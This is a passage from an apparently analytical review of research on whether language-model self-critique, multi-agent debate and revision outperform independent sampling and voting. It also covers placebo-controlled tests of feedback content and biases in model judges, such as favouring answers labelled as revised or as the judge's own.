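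Debate combines critique with voting, because the agents (separate copies of a model) read one another's answers, revise their own and usually vote at the end. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two by having five agents vote before they exchanged anything. Across seven benchmarks, a single Qwen2.5 agent with 7 billion parameters averaged 72.1%, the best version of debate 73.8%, and the early vote 76.9%. For Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Debate had the advantage of more computation, since two rounds require 15 answers and the vote requires only five.

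For Qwen, voting's lead came from simple arithmetic, where it scored 99%. On the other six benchmarks, the best debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. It is fairer to say that debate added nothing there than that it did harm.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Imagine that an agent's belief consists of $S$ tokens of the kind used in a lottery, and that a share $p$ of them support the correct answer. The agent reads $n$ answers and adds one token for each. If the agents it reads are also right with average probability $p$, about $np$ of the new tokens will support the correct answer, and the expected share afterwards is

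$$\frac{Sp + np}{S + n} = p.$$

For example, an agent with 6 of its 10 tokens on the right answer would on average gain 3 right tokens and 2 wrong ones from five peers. It would then have 9 out of 15, which is still 60%. Debate may make individual agents more or less accurate, but it doesn't change their accuracy on average. A quantity whose expected value after each step equals its current value is called a martingale.

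The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them. People who expect debate to work would reject that assumption, because they think a good argument should persuade more agents than a bad one. The experiments are better evidence, because the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round. Agents often reached the right answer and then abandoned it. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to prevent this, debate easily beat voting.

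*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that small models in a debate changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse, and that debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of the four tasks. But a vote among nine independent answers, which used about the same number of generated tokens, did as well as or better than debate on every task.

### Reading costs and waiting time

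All these comparisons become less favourable to critique if they also count the tokens a model reads. In the earlier example, with a 100-token question, the model reads about 2,950 tokens over three rounds but only 550 over five and a half fresh attempts, because it must reread the question and the current draft for each critique and revision. Self-Refine's prompts also include all the earlier drafts, which would raise its total.

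Mirzaei recalculated the computation used by best-of-eight on this basis, and its worst deficit grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debate and voting generated almost equal amounts of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total. The difference in price may be smaller, since providers often charge less for input than for output.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, treat reading and reasoning as competitors for a fixed number of tokens. Let $p$ be the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited room to reason, and $\phi(g)$ the fraction of it that the model reaches with room for $g$ tokens. Reading another answer leaves less room but may raise $p$ by some amount $\Delta p$. It can pay off only if

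$$\Delta p\,\phi(g_{\text{read}}) > p\,[\phi(g_{\text{fresh}}) - \phi(g_{\text{read}})].$$

Suppose $p$ is 80%, and a model reaches 95% of $p$ with a fresh start but only 90% after reading another agent's answer. Reading would then have to raise $p$ by more than 4.4 points to beat a fresh start. Nguyen and colleagues found no reliable increase from reading another agent's answer. Across 980 combinations of model, task, token limit and group size, voting matched or beat debate in 93%. Voting was significantly better in 57%, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%.

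These figures depend heavily on the token limit. On school mathematics with a 7B model, voting's lead fell from 42 points at 1,200 tokens to less than one point at 6,000. Current models can usually read and write far more than that, so the 93% figure is weak evidence of how much accuracy a user with plenty of tokens would lose by using critique.

Independent attempts are also faster. If each call takes five seconds, three rounds of critique take 35 seconds, because each of the seven calls needs the result of the previous one. Seven independent attempts can run at the same time and finish in about five seconds. This advantage disappears if the user can run only one call at a time.

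### Open-ended tasks

Voting works only when answers can match and be counted, as seven answers to the train question might but seven versions of a cover letter would not. Self-Refine's largest reported gains were on tasks such as dialogue, where voting isn't possible. Mirzaei accepts that critique may do well on such tasks, since a text can improve in many small ways and voting, critique's strongest competitor, can't be used.

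Other rival methods are possible. In machine translation, for example, researchers can generate several translations and choose the one most similar to the rest. This works like a vote, except that translations don't have to match exactly to count as agreeing. The method is called minimum Bayes risk decoding, and *Ladders in Chaos* (2026) lists it among the uses of repeated sampling.

Another option is to have a judge pick the best of several fresh answers, as Zhou and colleagues did for mathematics, programming and instruction following. In one condition, a judge model criticised an answer, the original model revised it up to nine times, and the judge picked the best version. In the other, the judge picked from ten answers that the model had written independently. Revision did not clearly beat both this selection and the model's ordinary first answer on any of the eight datasets. Revision's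 losses were largest for instruction following, the category closest to open-ended writing.

The models often stopped revising before they had used the whole budget. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 of the revisions and found that the critiques focused on style and sometimes praised clear but wrong solutions. Better critics might therefore improve the results. For one of the two instruction datasets, another language model judged which answers were best, so those results depend partly on its preferences.

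### Autoreason

*Autoreason* (SHL0MS, 2026) reports the main result in favour of revision at equal computation. Its method is meant to address a plausible fault in ordinary critique: models asked to find problems will find them even in good work. In the writing version, one model call criticises a text, another revises it, and a third combines the two versions. Three judges then rank the original, the revision and the combination without knowing which is which. The process stops when the original has won twice in a row.

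In the programming version, the model writes a program, analyses the problem in a structured way, and then revises the program four times using the results of some visible tests. Hidden tests determine the score. SHL0MS ran this version on 150 competition problems, with six model calls per problem.

| Author model | Autoreason | Ordinary critique and revision | "Single pass" | Best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
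| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 40% | 35% | 38% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 61% | 60% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% | 59% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 74% | 73% | not tested |

With Haiku 3.5, Autoreason beat the best of six attempts by 9 points. But the comparator was weak because it kept whichever program passed the most visible tests, and most problems had only one visible test, so the choice was often close to random. Even a random choice should do about as well on average as a single attempt, so the comparator's score of 31% suggests bad luck or a fault in the run.

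The paper is also inconsistent about what "single pass" means. Its description of the programming experiment defines a single pass as six independent attempts with the best one returned, which is almost the same as best of six. If that is what SHL0MS ran, the lead over repeated sampling with Haiku 3.5 was 2 points, not 9.

The advantage disappeared with the stronger Haiku 4.5. SHL0MS suggests that a more capable model can evaluate its own work and so needs less help from an elaborate procedure. The Sonnet results don't fully fit this explanation, since Autoreason led by 5 and 4 points. The lead with Sonnet 4.6 was not significant. With Sonnet 4, Autoreason was significantly better at solving problems that both methods had failed at the first attempt. That looks like a real but modest benefit that depends on test results from outside the model.

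Autoreason also beat a best-of-six comparator on three writing tasks, with an average score of 22.3 out of 35 to the comparator's 13.7. It used at least twice as many calls as the comparator had drafts, because each pass of the writing version takes about six calls and the process can't stop before the second pass. SHL0MS nevertheless calls the computation matched. The method's inventor ran the test, and language models judged the writing.

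### Stronger models

Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in these tests of critique, is well behind the best models of late 2026. Recent reviews are broader but give little reason to expect newer models to reverse the results. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) concludes that none of the work it reviews shows an off-the-shelf model producing better answers by revising than by making independent attempts. It attributes this to models' tendency to repeat their earlier answers when they can see them.

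According to *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), the checking that reasoning models do before they answer also does worse than parallel attempts at the same budget once the chain of reasoning is long enough. The paper cites a study of AI agents in which more reasoning effort did not raise accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark.

Mirzaei's results suggest an easy test for stronger models. Researchers could generate several answers to each question, ask the model to choose one, and look only at the cases where its choice differs from the majority answer and exactly one of the two is correct. If the model is right in more than half of these cases, its choices are more accurate than majority voting. The 7B model was right in at most a third of them.

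## Tests that replace the critique with an empty or unrelated one

Researchers can test whether the revising model uses the critique's content by replacing the critique, or the draft it refers to, with one that looks similar but contains no useful information. Comparing critique with repeated sampling can't show whether the model uses that content.

### Building a placebo

A placebo for the critique in the train example could be advice that suits any question, such as "check that each step follows from the last", or a critique of an unrelated answer, such as one about the capital of Peru. Researchers can also shuffle the real critiques across a set of questions, so that each question gets a critique written for another. Shuffling keeps the average length, vocabulary and tone the same, but the model may detect the mismatch and not use the critique.

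A placebo should match the real critique in length, format, tone, verdict and number of points. If the prompt also contains the draft, it should be the same draft in both versions. Perfect matching is impossible because changing the information in a critique also changes its form. For example, a critique that mentions 9:40 and 13:40 contains more numbers than general advice does, and the numbers alone might prompt the model to redo its arithmetic.

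Placebos other than critiques of similar questions can also leak useful information. An empty program, for example, may reveal the name a function is supposed to have. A placebo can also leave out too much. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) describes a pilot test of feedback on code in which the placebo prompt omitted the programming task as well as the error information, so almost any real feedback would have beaten it. İşcan found the mistake before the main experiment and restored the task.

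### Re-solving, scaffold and content

Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, used a placebo draft instead of a placebo critique. In their experiments, one model writes a draft, and a second model, the reviewer, looks for errors in it and gives its own answer in a single call. They measured accuracy in four conditions:

- $x_1$: the drafting model answers alone
- $x_2$: the reviewer gets the question and the real draft
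- $x_3$: the reviewer gets only the question and answers it directly
- $x_4$: the reviewer gets the question and an empty draft, with the same instructions as in $x_2$

The total gain from revision then splits into three parts:

$$x_2 - x_1 = \underbrace{(x_3 - x_1)}_{\text{re-solving}} + \underbrace{(x_4 - x_3)}_{\text{scaffold}} + \underbrace{(x_2 - x_4)}_{\text{content}}$$

Re-solving is the difference between the two models when each answers alone. The scaffold effect is what the reviewing instructions and the outline of a draft add to direct answering. The content effect is the difference between providing a real draft and providing an empty one.

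One test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Gemini Flash Lite, a small Google model, wrote drafts that were right 61.6% of the time. After OpenAI's GPT-5-mini reviewed them, accuracy rose 17.7 points to 79.3%. Most of this gain came from using a better model, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of revision. GPT-5-mini scored 76.3% when it answered directly and 74.7% when it reviewed an empty draft. The net gain of 35 correct answers therefore consists of 29 from re-solving the questions with GPT-5-mini, a loss of 3 from the review scaffold, and 9 from the drafts' content.

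Ning and colleagues emphasise that the content effect was not significant. But it accounts for a quarter of the gain, and a rough 95% interval runs from about zero to 9 points, so this result alone is weak evidence that the draft was useless. Their other multiple-choice results strengthen the evidence by adding a second pair of models and 451 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test. Overall, real drafts gained 17 correct answers for one pair and lost 17 for the other, so the average content effect is zero, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

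That average may obscure a real difference between the pairs. The gains came when GPT-5-mini reviewed drafts from a model not far behind it, while the losses came when Gemini Flash, which scored 89.9% alone on GPQA, reviewed drafts from GPT-4o-mini, which scored 33.3%. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large between the pairs, but with only two pairs, the gap could have other causes.

The empty draft was also not very convincing. It contained the words "does not address the current question", and a formula had picked its answer letter without regard to the question. This resembles giving patients a pill labelled as a placebo, because a reviewer can easily dismiss such a draft. A draft that looked normal but contained nothing useful might have lowered the reviewer's score, which would have made the real drafts look more valuable by comparison.

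The identity holds for any four numbers, so it doesn't confirm that the parts are separate causes. Ning and colleagues measured the value of content only when reviewing instructions were present, and, as in a dismantling study, it might be different without them. In self-critique, the same model writes and reviews the draft, so $x_1$ and $x_3$ are the same condition. The re-solving term then reflects only noise, and the rest of the gain must come from the scaffold and the content.

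### Empty programs and weak drafts

The results for programming were very different. Ning and colleagues used 1,054 competition problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The empty draft was a short program with the right outline but no working code.

| Task | Drafter → reviewer | Draft alone | Review of real draft | Direct answer by reviewer | Review of empty draft | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
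| GPQA | Gemini Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | 61.6% | 79.3% | 76.3% | 74.7% | +4.5 |
| GPQA | GPT-4o-mini → Gemini Flash | 33.3% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% | −3.0 |
| GPQA | GPT-5-mini → Gemini Flash Lite | 77.3% | 72.2% | 62.6% | 57.6% | +14.6 |
| GPQA | Gemini Flash → GPT-4o-mini | 89.9% | 57.6% | 34.3% | 30.8% | +26.8 |
| Coding | Gemini Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | 50.6% | 83.9% | 61.1% | 87.0% | −3.1 |
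| Coding | GPT-4o-mini → Gemini Flash | 28.5% | 78.1% | 43.1% | 86.0% | −7.9 |
| Coding | GPT-5-mini → Gemini Flash Lite | 59.5% | 64.6% | 52.2% | 61.4% | +3.2 |
| Coding | Gemini Flash → GPT-4o-mini | 43.7% | 51.6% | 28.2% | 26.5% | +25.1 |

A stronger model did much better when it reviewed a weaker model's program than when it answered directly, but it did better still when it was given the empty program. For the first pair, the stronger model scored 0.6 points lower with the real program than with the empty one on easy problems, and 5.1 points lower on hard ones. Ning and colleagues suggest that reviewers keep the weak model's poor choices, such as a fragile way of reading the input, even when they could have written a better program from scratch.

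Surprisingly, a program that does nothing raised GPT-5-mini's score by 26 points and Gemini Flash's by 43. According to Ning and colleagues, the empty program turns the task into finishing a submission, so the model takes more care to read the input and print the output in the required way. Some of the empty programs contained the correct function name, which could have leaked information, so they replaced it with a generic one. Scores fell by less than a point.

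However, the instructions changed along with the draft. The direct prompt contained only a request for a solution, while the reviewing prompt included instructions to look carefully for errors and improve the program. The experiment had no condition with careful instructions but no draft, so the empty program may have contributed little. Much of the scaffold effect could reflect a poor direct prompt, like the one that inflated Self-Refine's gain on the concept-coverage task.

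### When the stronger model writes the draft

Ning and colleagues also swapped the models' roles. The weaker model, now the reviewer, did significantly better with the stronger model's drafts than with empty ones in five of six comparisons. GPT-4o-mini, for example, answered 34.3% of the GPQA questions correctly on its own and 57.6% with Gemini Flash's drafts. The exception was on Humanity's Last Exam, where only 18% of the stronger model's drafts were right, so they contained little worth using.

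This is good evidence that models can use the content of a draft when it is better than what they would write themselves. But it doesn't justify adding the review, because on GPQA the strong models' drafts were more accurate without it. Gemini Flash's drafts were right 89.9% of the time before GPT-4o-mini reviewed them, and the review lowered that by 32 points. The weaker reviewers did improve the strong models' programs, by 5 and 8 points, perhaps because many of those programs had failed over simple formatting problems.

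### Failed tests and generic advice

A report of failed tests resembles a critique more than a draft does. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, Mehmet İşcan gave such reports to three coding models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The main sample had 290 cases, each pairing a model with a Python problem it had tried eight times without passing the visible tests. For each case, the model made four new attempts under each of five conditions. A case counted as solved if at least one attempt passed both the visible tests and a further set that was not shown in any prompt.

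| What the prompt added to the task | Cases solved out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| The failed program | 8 |
| Up to six failed tests | 15 |
| The failed program and up to six failed tests | 26 |
| The failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |

The generic bullet points were the placebo. The placebo prompts had the same program, instruction to write a corrected solution, template and number of points as the prompts with real test results. Software checked that none of the generic points mentioned a function name or a value from the tests. The placebo prompts averaged 1,476 characters, and the prompts with real results averaged 1,483. Twenty-two cases were solved only with the real results, and seven only with the placebo. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), but the real results also contain more numbers and code-like text, so their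 form could explain some of it.

Yet the models did just as well with no feedback. They solved 26 cases by blind resampling and 26 when shown the failed program with its test results, though 20 of the cases solved each way were not solved the other way. The test results seem to have offset the harm from showing the failed program. In a follow-up, İşcan told the models that their solution had failed but did not show them the program, and they solved 23 cases. The instruction alone therefore probably did little harm, and the likely cause is the program or the extra length of the prompt.

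The conditions also form a 2×2 factorial experiment, varying whether the prompt includes the program and whether it includes the test results. Adding the test results raised the number of solved cases by 18 when the program was in the prompt, but lowered it by 11 when it was not.

Information about errors had a clear advantage over the placebo in the main experiment, but that advantage has also not held up well in other samples. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the real results led to two fewer solved cases than the generic points, though this sample was too small to settle anything. İşcan then tested near misses, in which an earlier attempt had passed at least a third of the visible tests. In the original data, showing the program with its test results had beaten blind resampling by 10 cases in this group. On 69 such cases with fresh attempts, it beat blind resampling by 6, which was not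 significant, and the placebo by only 1. A fuller record of what the program had done when it ran also beat its own placebo by 1.

### Placebos in prompts and trained weights

A model might use error information better if a system learned from that information over time. İşcan tested this in two ways on 40 problems that were difficult for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model had four attempts at each problem in every condition, and only the visible tests counted.

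The prompt experiment used a controller, a program that learns from past errors how to prompt the model for a repair. The model solved 10 problems with the controller, compared with 7 when the controller stopped learning during the test. İşcan also tested two placebos. One kept the layout of the prompt but removed the facts about the error, and the model solved 12 problems. The other inserted facts about an error in a different problem, and the model solved 8.

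In the other experiment, İşcan trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original weights. Each of the 1,964 training examples paired a task and a failed program with a description of the error. İşcan also trained a placebo adapter on the same descriptions, shuffled so that every task had the wrong one. (Random rewards serve a similar purpose in tests of reinforcement learning.) The model solved 8 problems with the real adapter, 10 with the placebo and 8 with neither.

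İşcan confirmed that the real adapter was working: the model's output changed when the adapter was on and returned exactly to the original when it was off. A failure to apply the adapter therefore doesn't explain the poor result. But in all three versions, the model could see real error information in its third and fourth attempts if it had not yet solved the problem, so the experiment tests what training on such information adds, not whether the information itself is useful.

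### Why a tie is not proof of equivalence

In both experiments in *Form, Not Content?*, the placebos scored at least as well as the real error information, except for the placebo with the wrong facts. But the comparisons are too small to establish that the content makes no difference. In each one, the two conditions gave different results on at most eight problems. The model solved four problems only with the real adapter and four others only without it. A rough 95% interval for the adapter's effect runs from 14 points worse to 14 points better, so this tie is consistent with a real benefit of 10 points.

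To show that two conditions are equivalent, researchers need to choose in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. If the conditions disagreed on a fifth of the problems, as they did here, a margin of 5 points would require about 700 problems. İşcan had 40 and therefore does not claim equivalence.

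The earlier tie between blind resampling and the program with its test results is more precise, with an interval of ±4.4 points. But the models solved only 9% of cases in each condition, so one could still be much better than the other in relative terms. Ning and colleagues' combined multiple-choice result comes closest to showing equivalence, because their average content effect was within about 2 points of zero, although they didn't set a margin in advance either.

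The small size of the models would still be a problem with a larger sample. To benefit from a failed test, a model must work out why its program gave the wrong output. A model with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters may often be unable to do this, in which case a real report will help it no more than a fake one. İşcan also chose problems that had already proved difficult for these models. Olausson and colleagues found that human explanations of errors greatly increased the share of GPT-4's repairs that worked, so the null results for small models may be weak evidence about capable ones.

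### Another call's failure

Small models also tend to copy what is in the prompt. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied what happens after a model makes a mistake with a software tool, such as leaving a required detail out of a calendar entry. The usual practice is to add the failed call and the error message to the prompt and let the model continue. Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and found that this made them more likely to repeat the mistake. Among four possible calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

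Gumaan tested whether any failure in the prompt would make any mistake more likely by replacing the record of the failed call with "someone else's failure", a different wrong call with its own error message. Most of the increase disappeared, so the models were mainly copying the particular call in front of them. The remaining increase is hard to interpret because both wrong calls were altered versions of the same correct call and shared most of their text, which leaked information into the placebo. A failed call to an unrelated tool would have been a cleaner placebo.

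Gumaan also kept the failed call but replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. 83% of the increase remained, and lengthening the acknowledgement to match the error message made little difference. When Gumaan removed the call and wrote only that attempt 1 had failed, the increase almost vanished. Describing what had gone wrong did no better than this note. In these tests, the presence of the failed call mattered far more than any text about it in the prompt.

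This may explain why İşcan's models did so badly when they saw only their failed program. It also complicates placebo tests, because a failed attempt in the prompt can itself affect the model's output. If real feedback beats a placebo that includes the attempt, the feedback may only be undoing harm that the attempt caused. Testing for this requires a condition without the attempt.

Removing the failed call altogether can make repetition worse. In a test with one model of 0.5 billion parameters and 24 tasks, it raised the share of failed calls that were exact repeats from 31% to 80%. The model always chose the most probable next token, so the same prompt produced the same mistake. Blind resampling avoids this by choosing tokens partly at random. Less repetition does not necessarily mean more success, however. When Gumaan blocked the model from repeating a failed call, exact repeats fell to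 8%, but the model still completed 42% of the tasks, the same as before.

### Correct feedback that models fail to use

Poor feedback is one reason revision fails, but some models fail even with perfect feedback. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that software can check, such as an exact word count, required words in set positions, or limits on sentence length. There were three types of task, with 480 tasks of each type. After each draft, the software listed every rule the text still broke, reporting, for instance, that the text was 11 words too long. Each model could revise its text up to eight times.

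Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, to 99.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Model size explained only part of the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 75.8% of cases and Qwen3 32B, four times as large, in 56.0%. Jiang and colleagues also had models revise identical first drafts on the word-count tasks. Llama 3.1 8B still finished between 43 and 77 points ahead of three other models, so its advantage did not come from writing better first drafts.

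The main experiment had no placebo, so it can't separate the effect of the reports from the effect of eight more attempts. Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the feedback's content. They kept the draft fixed and varied only the target length, which changed the number of words the feedback told the model to add or remove. A model that uses this number should make larger changes when the number is larger.

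Gemma 2 9B's typical changes followed the requested ones fairly closely, while Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero for every request, from cutting 10 words to adding 20. The task and the feedback both stated the new target, so we can't tell which of them a responsive model was following. Responding well to one request was also not enough for success over several rounds, as Gemma 2 9B completed only 29.6% of the word-count tasks.

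Many models got stuck repeating themselves, and between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, contained an exact repeat of an earlier text. In some of these runs, Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier exchanges but kept the current text and its feedback. On the word-count tasks, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's chance of producing something new at the next step by 42 percentage points, but raised its chance of eventually succeeding by only 11. In some other combinations of model and task, deleting the earlier exchanges increased repetition.

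### Guidance from the marking scheme

More capable models can use specific guidance very well, at least when it describes how a marker will judge their work. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether an essay identifies the main phenomenon in a passage. GPT-4.1 marks each answer against the checklist.

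When models had to find their own faults, revision barely helped. By the fifth turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro had gained 1.8 points and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had lost 0.1. In the guided version, where the next prompt included the checklist items the model had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. Most of the other commercial models, and most open models with at least 70 billion parameters, scored above 90%, while Llama 3.1 8B gained 28.7 points. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may find more of their own faults.

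The contrast is striking, but the guidance came from the same checklist that determined the score. A failed item shows the model both what was wrong with its answer and what the scoring rewards, much as a student might see the marking scheme before resubmitting an essay. A better comparison would include the whole checklist in the first prompt, which is essentially how Huang and colleagues showed that the first prompt in Self-Refine was weak. A suitable placebo would list items that the answer already satisfied, or items from another problem.

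In a partly guided version of the test, the model sees only some of the checklist items and has to work out the rest. Improvement on the hidden items would be better evidence that the guidance helped the model judge its own work. Lee and colleagues conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly struggles to identify which parts of an answer need correction. The large gap between the guided and unguided results fits this conclusion, even if part of the gap comes from revealing the criteria.

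### When the content of feedback matters

The content of feedback is most likely to matter when it gives the reviser something it would not have produced itself, such as a better model's draft, the result of running a program or a marker's criteria. A model that criticises its own answer has no outside source, so its critique can only bring out knowledge the model had but did not use, as in the train example.

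None of these experiments tests that case directly. Ning and colleagues replaced drafts, and their reviewer never wrote a separate critique. İşcan and Gumaan used information from running programs and tools, mostly with very small models. The larger models in the other two studies were not tested with a placebo. A direct test would have a capable model revise the same drafts twice, once with its own critiques and once with matched placebos. Without such a test, there is little basis for estimating how much of Self-Refine's gain depends on the content of its critiques.

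Useful content helps only if the model can act on it and if its form doesn't do more harm than the content does good. A capable model may be able to ignore a bad draft or a failed program, but even GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash wrote worse programs when they saw a weak model's code than when they saw an empty outline. A developer who already has test results may therefore want to try a prompt that describes the failure in words and leaves out the failed program. İşcan's models did poorly with test results alone, so this may not work for every model.

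## Judges who know or can guess which answer was revised

Most of the placebo experiments checked answers with an answer key or program tests. Conversations and essays have neither, so a person or a model has to judge whether the revision improves on the draft. A judge who knows which answer is the revision may rate it higher for that reason alone. The judge's belief that revising helps would then appear in the results as evidence that it does.

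### Blind and non-blind assessors in clinical trials

Clinical researchers can measure this kind of bias by having two people assess the same patients, one who knows which treatment each patient received and one who doesn't. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, analysed 21 trials that did this, with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a wound had healed, and most required some judgement. For each trial, they divided the non-blind assessors' odds ratio for treatment failure by the blind assessors' odds ratio, so a result below 1 means the treatment looked better to the assessors who knew who had received it. The average was 0.64 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96).

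Suppose a treatment fails in 50% of control patients and, according to blind assessors, in 40% of treated patients. The odds ratio is 0.67. Multiplying it by 0.64 gives 0.43, so non-blind assessors would report failure in only about 30% of treated patients. The apparent benefit would rise from 10 percentage points to about 20.

Misjudging very few patients can produce a bias like this. In a typical trial, the two kinds of assessor agreed on 78% of patients, and reclassifying 3% of patients would have removed the difference between them. The non-blind assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than the blind ones in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treatment groups, so they were lenient towards all patients, but more so towards treated ones. High agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are unbiased. This includes GPT-4's agreement with human judges, which was above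 80% in Zheng's tests.

The bias also varied a great deal. The non-blind assessors were more optimistic in 15 of the 21 trials but not in the other six. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a 2016 review, gives similar average results for other subjective outcomes. On rating scales, non-blind assessment increased the apparent effect of treatment by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.40).

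The same review found no average difference in comparisons between trials with blind assessors and trials without them (a ratio of 1.01). But these comparisons combined subjective outcomes with objective ones, which leave an assessor little to interpret, and the trials could have differed in many other ways. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a 2023 meta-analysis, also found signs of exaggeration in comparisons between trials, but describes that evidence as less certain than the evidence from two assessments of the same patients.

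The bias can be conscious or unconscious and often favours the experimental treatment, according to the review *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*. Even an assessor who starts out blind may learn which treatment a patient received if the patient mentions something the therapist said.

### Telling a judge that an answer was revised

AI researchers can test the effect of this knowledge more directly, because they can show a judge the same answer with and without a label. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, named the effect "refinement-aware bias". They had six models score refined answers to 500 questions, first without the refinement history and then with it. Four models gave slightly higher average scores with the history, by 0.09 to 0.17 points. GPT-4o's average was 0.24 points lower and ChatGPT's was 0.29 points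 lower.

These results don't support Ye and colleagues' remark that the judge consistently scored refined answers higher. Their measure of error also doesn't record the direction of the change, so it can't distinguish a judge that marks refined answers down from one that marks them up. And because the history included the original answer, the judge's score might have changed because it could compare the two versions, rather than because it knew about the refinement.

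Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, ran a cleaner test. They took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and, without changing the answers, added a note saying that the response had been "carefully revised and professionally refined". They told the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, to be strict and reply only with a score from 1 to 10. With the note, the average score it gave rose from 5.84 to 6.61. The increase ranged from 0.41 points on school mathematics to 1.15 on graduate-level science questions, perhaps because the judge relied more on the note when it couldn't check the answer.

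They tested several other changes on the same judge, some of which a round of critique and revision could easily introduce.

| Change to the answer | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Note saying that it has been carefully revised | +0.77 |
| Note saying that it is raw AI output nobody has reviewed | −0.57 |
| Slightly longer wording | +0.16 |
| Shorter wording | −0.60 |
| A few scholarly terms | +0.17 |
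| Emotional wording | −0.07 |
| An invented citation | +0.02 |
| "Citation needed" markers and a note that the claims are unsupported | −0.79 |

The exact size of the first effect is uncertain, since this kind of note shifted the score by only 0.38 points in another experiment in the paper. But the effect doesn't seem to be a general response to praise, because the score fell by 0.46 points when a note said that most earlier reviewers had liked the answer.

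For the other six judges, Xu and colleagues average the effects of five flattering cues, so the effect of the revision note can't be separated. The average was 0.24 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.02 for GPT-4.1, with the other judges in between. For GPT-4.1, the five effects therefore add up to about 0.1 points, so the revision note raised its scores by at most that much, unless some of the other cues lowered them.

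Unfavourable cues still lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 0.36 points on average, and all seven judges reacted more strongly to unfavourable cues than to favourable ones. A study that labels one answer "first draft" and the other "revised" could therefore produce a false gain mostly by lowering the draft's score.

People may react differently from the model. Three graduate students compared 250 pairs of answers with and without a note about revision. Their average overall rating was 2.99, on a scale where 3 means equal quality. Xu and colleagues conclude that nothing a competent human would notice can explain the model's response. But the students had both versions side by side and could see that the answers were identical, while the model scored one answer at a time. Someone who reads a single essay and hears that an AI has improved it can't make that comparison, and the clinical trials suggest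 that people's judgements can shift when they know how something was treated.

A judge can rationally give weight to a label that says an answer was revised. If careful revision usually improves answers, the label is some evidence of quality, especially for a judge that can't check the answer. But in an experiment on whether revision helps, relying on that assumption is circular.

### Labels that identify the author

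In self-critique, the model that wrote the draft and the revision may also judge them. If the prompt refers to "your answer", it identifies the judge as the author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how this information affects judgments when the content stays the same.

Chae and colleagues wanted material with no recognisable writing style, so they had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated one another's selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. In the main experiment, each selection appeared once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", regardless of which model had made it. The judges rated selections labelled as their own 0.43 points higher on average. Which model had actually made a selection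 had no significant effect, as intended, because Chae and colleagues had matched the selections on the scores each judge gave them without labels.

All ten judges rated selections higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label. Compared with their scores for unlabelled selections, six judges gave higher scores with "own" and lower scores with "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised only their "own" scores, and GPT-5.5 lowered only its "other" scores. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered "other" more.

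The effect was smaller and less uniform for 90 research proposals, which the judges rated from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Subtracting a fixed amount from every self-labelled score would therefore make some scores less accurate.

These labels matter most when self-critique competes with another model's answers. If a model compares its own draft with its own revision and both carry the "own" label, much of the effect should cancel out. It wouldn't cancel out if the prompt called the revision "your improved answer" and the comparator "another model's answer". (A judge may also favour its own answers when nobody tells it which they are, but that is a separate problem.)

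### Showing the judge an earlier score

Some systems score an answer, revise it, and keep the old score in the prompt when they score the new version. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the old score affects the new one. People show a similar effect, called anchoring, when an irrelevant number pulls their estimates towards it.

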